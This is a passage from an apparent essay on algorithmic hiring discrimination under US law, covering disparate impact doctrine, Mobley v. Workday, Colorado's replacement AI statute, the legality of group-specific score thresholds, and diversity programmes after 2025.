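Katyal (2019), in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, defends this kind of private regulation. She argues that legislators in the United States are reluctant to act, and that companies should adopt codes of conduct and publish impact statements. She also wants protection for whistleblowers, because trade secrecy hides many algorithms from the people they harm. Whistleblowers could expose a company that would rather say nothing. A voluntary code is less useful against such a company because it can decline to adopt one.

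### Intent and effect in American law

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A woman who claims disparate treatment has to show that the employer treated her worse because of her sex, which normally means proving intent. Such a claim works when a manager refuses to hire women, but rarely when the employer uses a model trained on his decisions, because the model's developers may have meant no harm and may even have deleted the column for sex.

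Disparate impact is the better fit because such cases rest on statistics and need no proof of intent, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains. *Help Wanted, Screened by Algorithms*, in the University of Miami's law review, sets out the steps. The applicant identifies a specific, seemingly neutral practice that has a statistically significant effect on a protected group. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. The applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused an alternative that would have met its needs without such an effect.

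The applicant does not have to know how the bias arose. The practice could be a score learned from prejudiced decisions, a model trained on too few minority files, or a rule against career breaks that a team without parents thought harmless.

Small groups may find the first step difficult. Suppose a tool recommends 500 of 1,000 majority applicants and 160 of 400 minority applicants. If the tool treated the groups alike, a gap this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. If there were only 40 minority applicants and it recommended 16, the gap would be the same size but would arise by chance more than one time in five, and a court might well find the evidence too weak. A group with few members in the training data may therefore also have too few applicants to prove the harm.

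An employer might try to pass the second step by showing that its model accurately predicts supervisors' ratings, so an applicant who thinks the supervisors were prejudiced will have to challenge the ratings too. The third step gives employers a reason to look for better labels, because an employer takes a legal risk if it refuses to use a label it knows works as well and harms fewer people.

### The order against disparate impact

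On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on disparate impact. It directed the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces employment discrimination law, to stop using the theory, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. The EEOC has also deleted its guidance on assessing the unequal effects of hiring software.

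Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and the order cannot repeal that law, so applicants can still sue. But they will have to gather the statistics without the agency's help, and many people rejected by software never learn that it was used.

Supporters of the order argue that liability without intent pushes employers to balance their workforces by race, since that is the surest way to avoid a lawsuit. They add that groups can have unequal results that an employer did not cause. Both arguments have some merit, for the same reasons that count against demographic parity.

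The law does not require equal results from an employer that can justify its practice. A model has no intentions, so if the law covered only intentional discrimination, most people harmed by a model's discrimination would have no claim. Machine learning is therefore a strong reason to keep disparate impact liability.

### The case against Workday

The leading case concerns Workday, whose software many employers use to screen applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use the software and got no offers. In July 2024 a federal court in California dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but let the disparate impact claims proceed (Labor and Employment Law Insights, 2025).

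Workday was not going to employ Mobley, so the court had to decide whether he could sue it. According to Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the court refused to treat Workday as an employment agency but accepted that it could be its customers' agent, because they had plausibly handed over to it their usual job of rejecting and advancing candidates. This matters for data bias and reporting bias because a vendor often knows far more than its customers about the training data and is better placed to correct these biases.

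In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed the age claims to go forward on behalf of a group that may include millions of applicants, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025). Workday argued in January 2026 that federal age law does not let job applicants sue over disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts had reached the same conclusion, according to HR Dive. The California judge still allowed the claims, and on 6 July refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. A higher court could still side with Workday.

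No court has yet ruled on whether the software discriminates. Lawyers at Duane Morris stress that a June 2026 decision in Mobley's favour was not a judgment on the merits. Even if he wins, statistics on who passed the screening may not show whether the cause was biased labels, scarce data or careless design.

### Colorado's retreat

In 2024 Colorado became the first state to pass a comprehensive law on AI. The law would have required companies to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which is closer to the European approach, but it never took effect. The state postponed it from February to June 2026, and on 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189. The replacement will apply from 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

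The law replacing the Colorado AI Act drops the duty to prevent discrimination, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains. It also drops the duty to carry out impact assessments. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to worries about overregulation, which the Trump administration's campaign against state AI laws and the delay in Europe also reflected.

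Companies will still have to tell people when an automated tool was involved in an important decision about them, such as hiring. People who get an unfavourable decision will be able to correct false personal information and, in some cases, ask for a human to reconsider. But many industries are exempt and only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the law, as EPIC complains in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*.

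The right to correct one's own file does little about data bias. A rejected woman's file may be accurate, because the prejudiced labels are in the files of women who applied years earlier. A human reviewer could help her more, if the reviewer does not simply defer to the score.

### Remedies that may be illegal

A company can break the law by trying to correct a biased model. If it recommends women who score above 0.3 and men who score above 0.5, a man with a score of 0.4 can say that he lost his chance because of his sex. In 1991 Congress banned the use of different cutoff scores by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin in employment-related tests. A court could well decide that a model's score is such a test. In 2025 the Supreme Court confirmed in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* that members of a majority do not need stronger evidence than anyone else to bring a discrimination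 claim.

The argument for separate thresholds is that prejudiced labels have lowered women's scores. This is a good argument about women on average, but it is less persuasive to the man who scored 0.4, because his own score may be correct.

The timing of a correction can also matter. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven had thrown out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done better than Black and Hispanic ones. The Supreme Court ruled that this was disparate treatment, since the city had no strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate impact case. But the Court also said that employers may consider how to make a test fair to people of every race while they are designing it.

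This favours changing the label, which a company can do before it scores anybody and without treating applicants differently by group. Reweighing and constraints on training are harder to classify. They use the race or sex of past applicants, but the finished model can score a new applicant without either. Courts have not settled whether this counts as fair design or as a preference.

### Diversity programmes after 2025

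With narrow exceptions, Title VII also bars an American company from hiring, promoting or assigning people because of their race or sex, even to correct an imbalance in its team.

In January 2025 President Trump revoked a 1965 order that had required federal contractors to take affirmative action, and told agencies to make contractors and grant recipients certify that they run no illegal diversity programmes. A company that certifies this falsely may face claims under the False Claims Act, which punishes fraud against the government. Trump's order did not define which programmes are illegal. In March, the EEOC and the Justice Department warned that quotas could break the law, as could training or staff groups open only to some races or to one sex.

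Supporters of these actions say that a candidate who loses a job because of race suffers the same wrong whatever group she belongs to. Critics reply that the government has attached large penalties to a vague term, so companies will also drop lawful measures, such as advertising jobs more widely. Both could be right, because a rule can justifiably forbid quotas and still deter companies from these lawful measures.

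The safest course for a company worried about blind spots is to look for the knowledge it needs. It can ask for a developer who knows African American English or has worked with deaf customers, and consider anyone who qualifies. If it reserves the job for a Black or female developer, it is choosing by race or sex, even if its reasons are good. It can also consult people outside the company about the label and the test groups without changing whom it employs.
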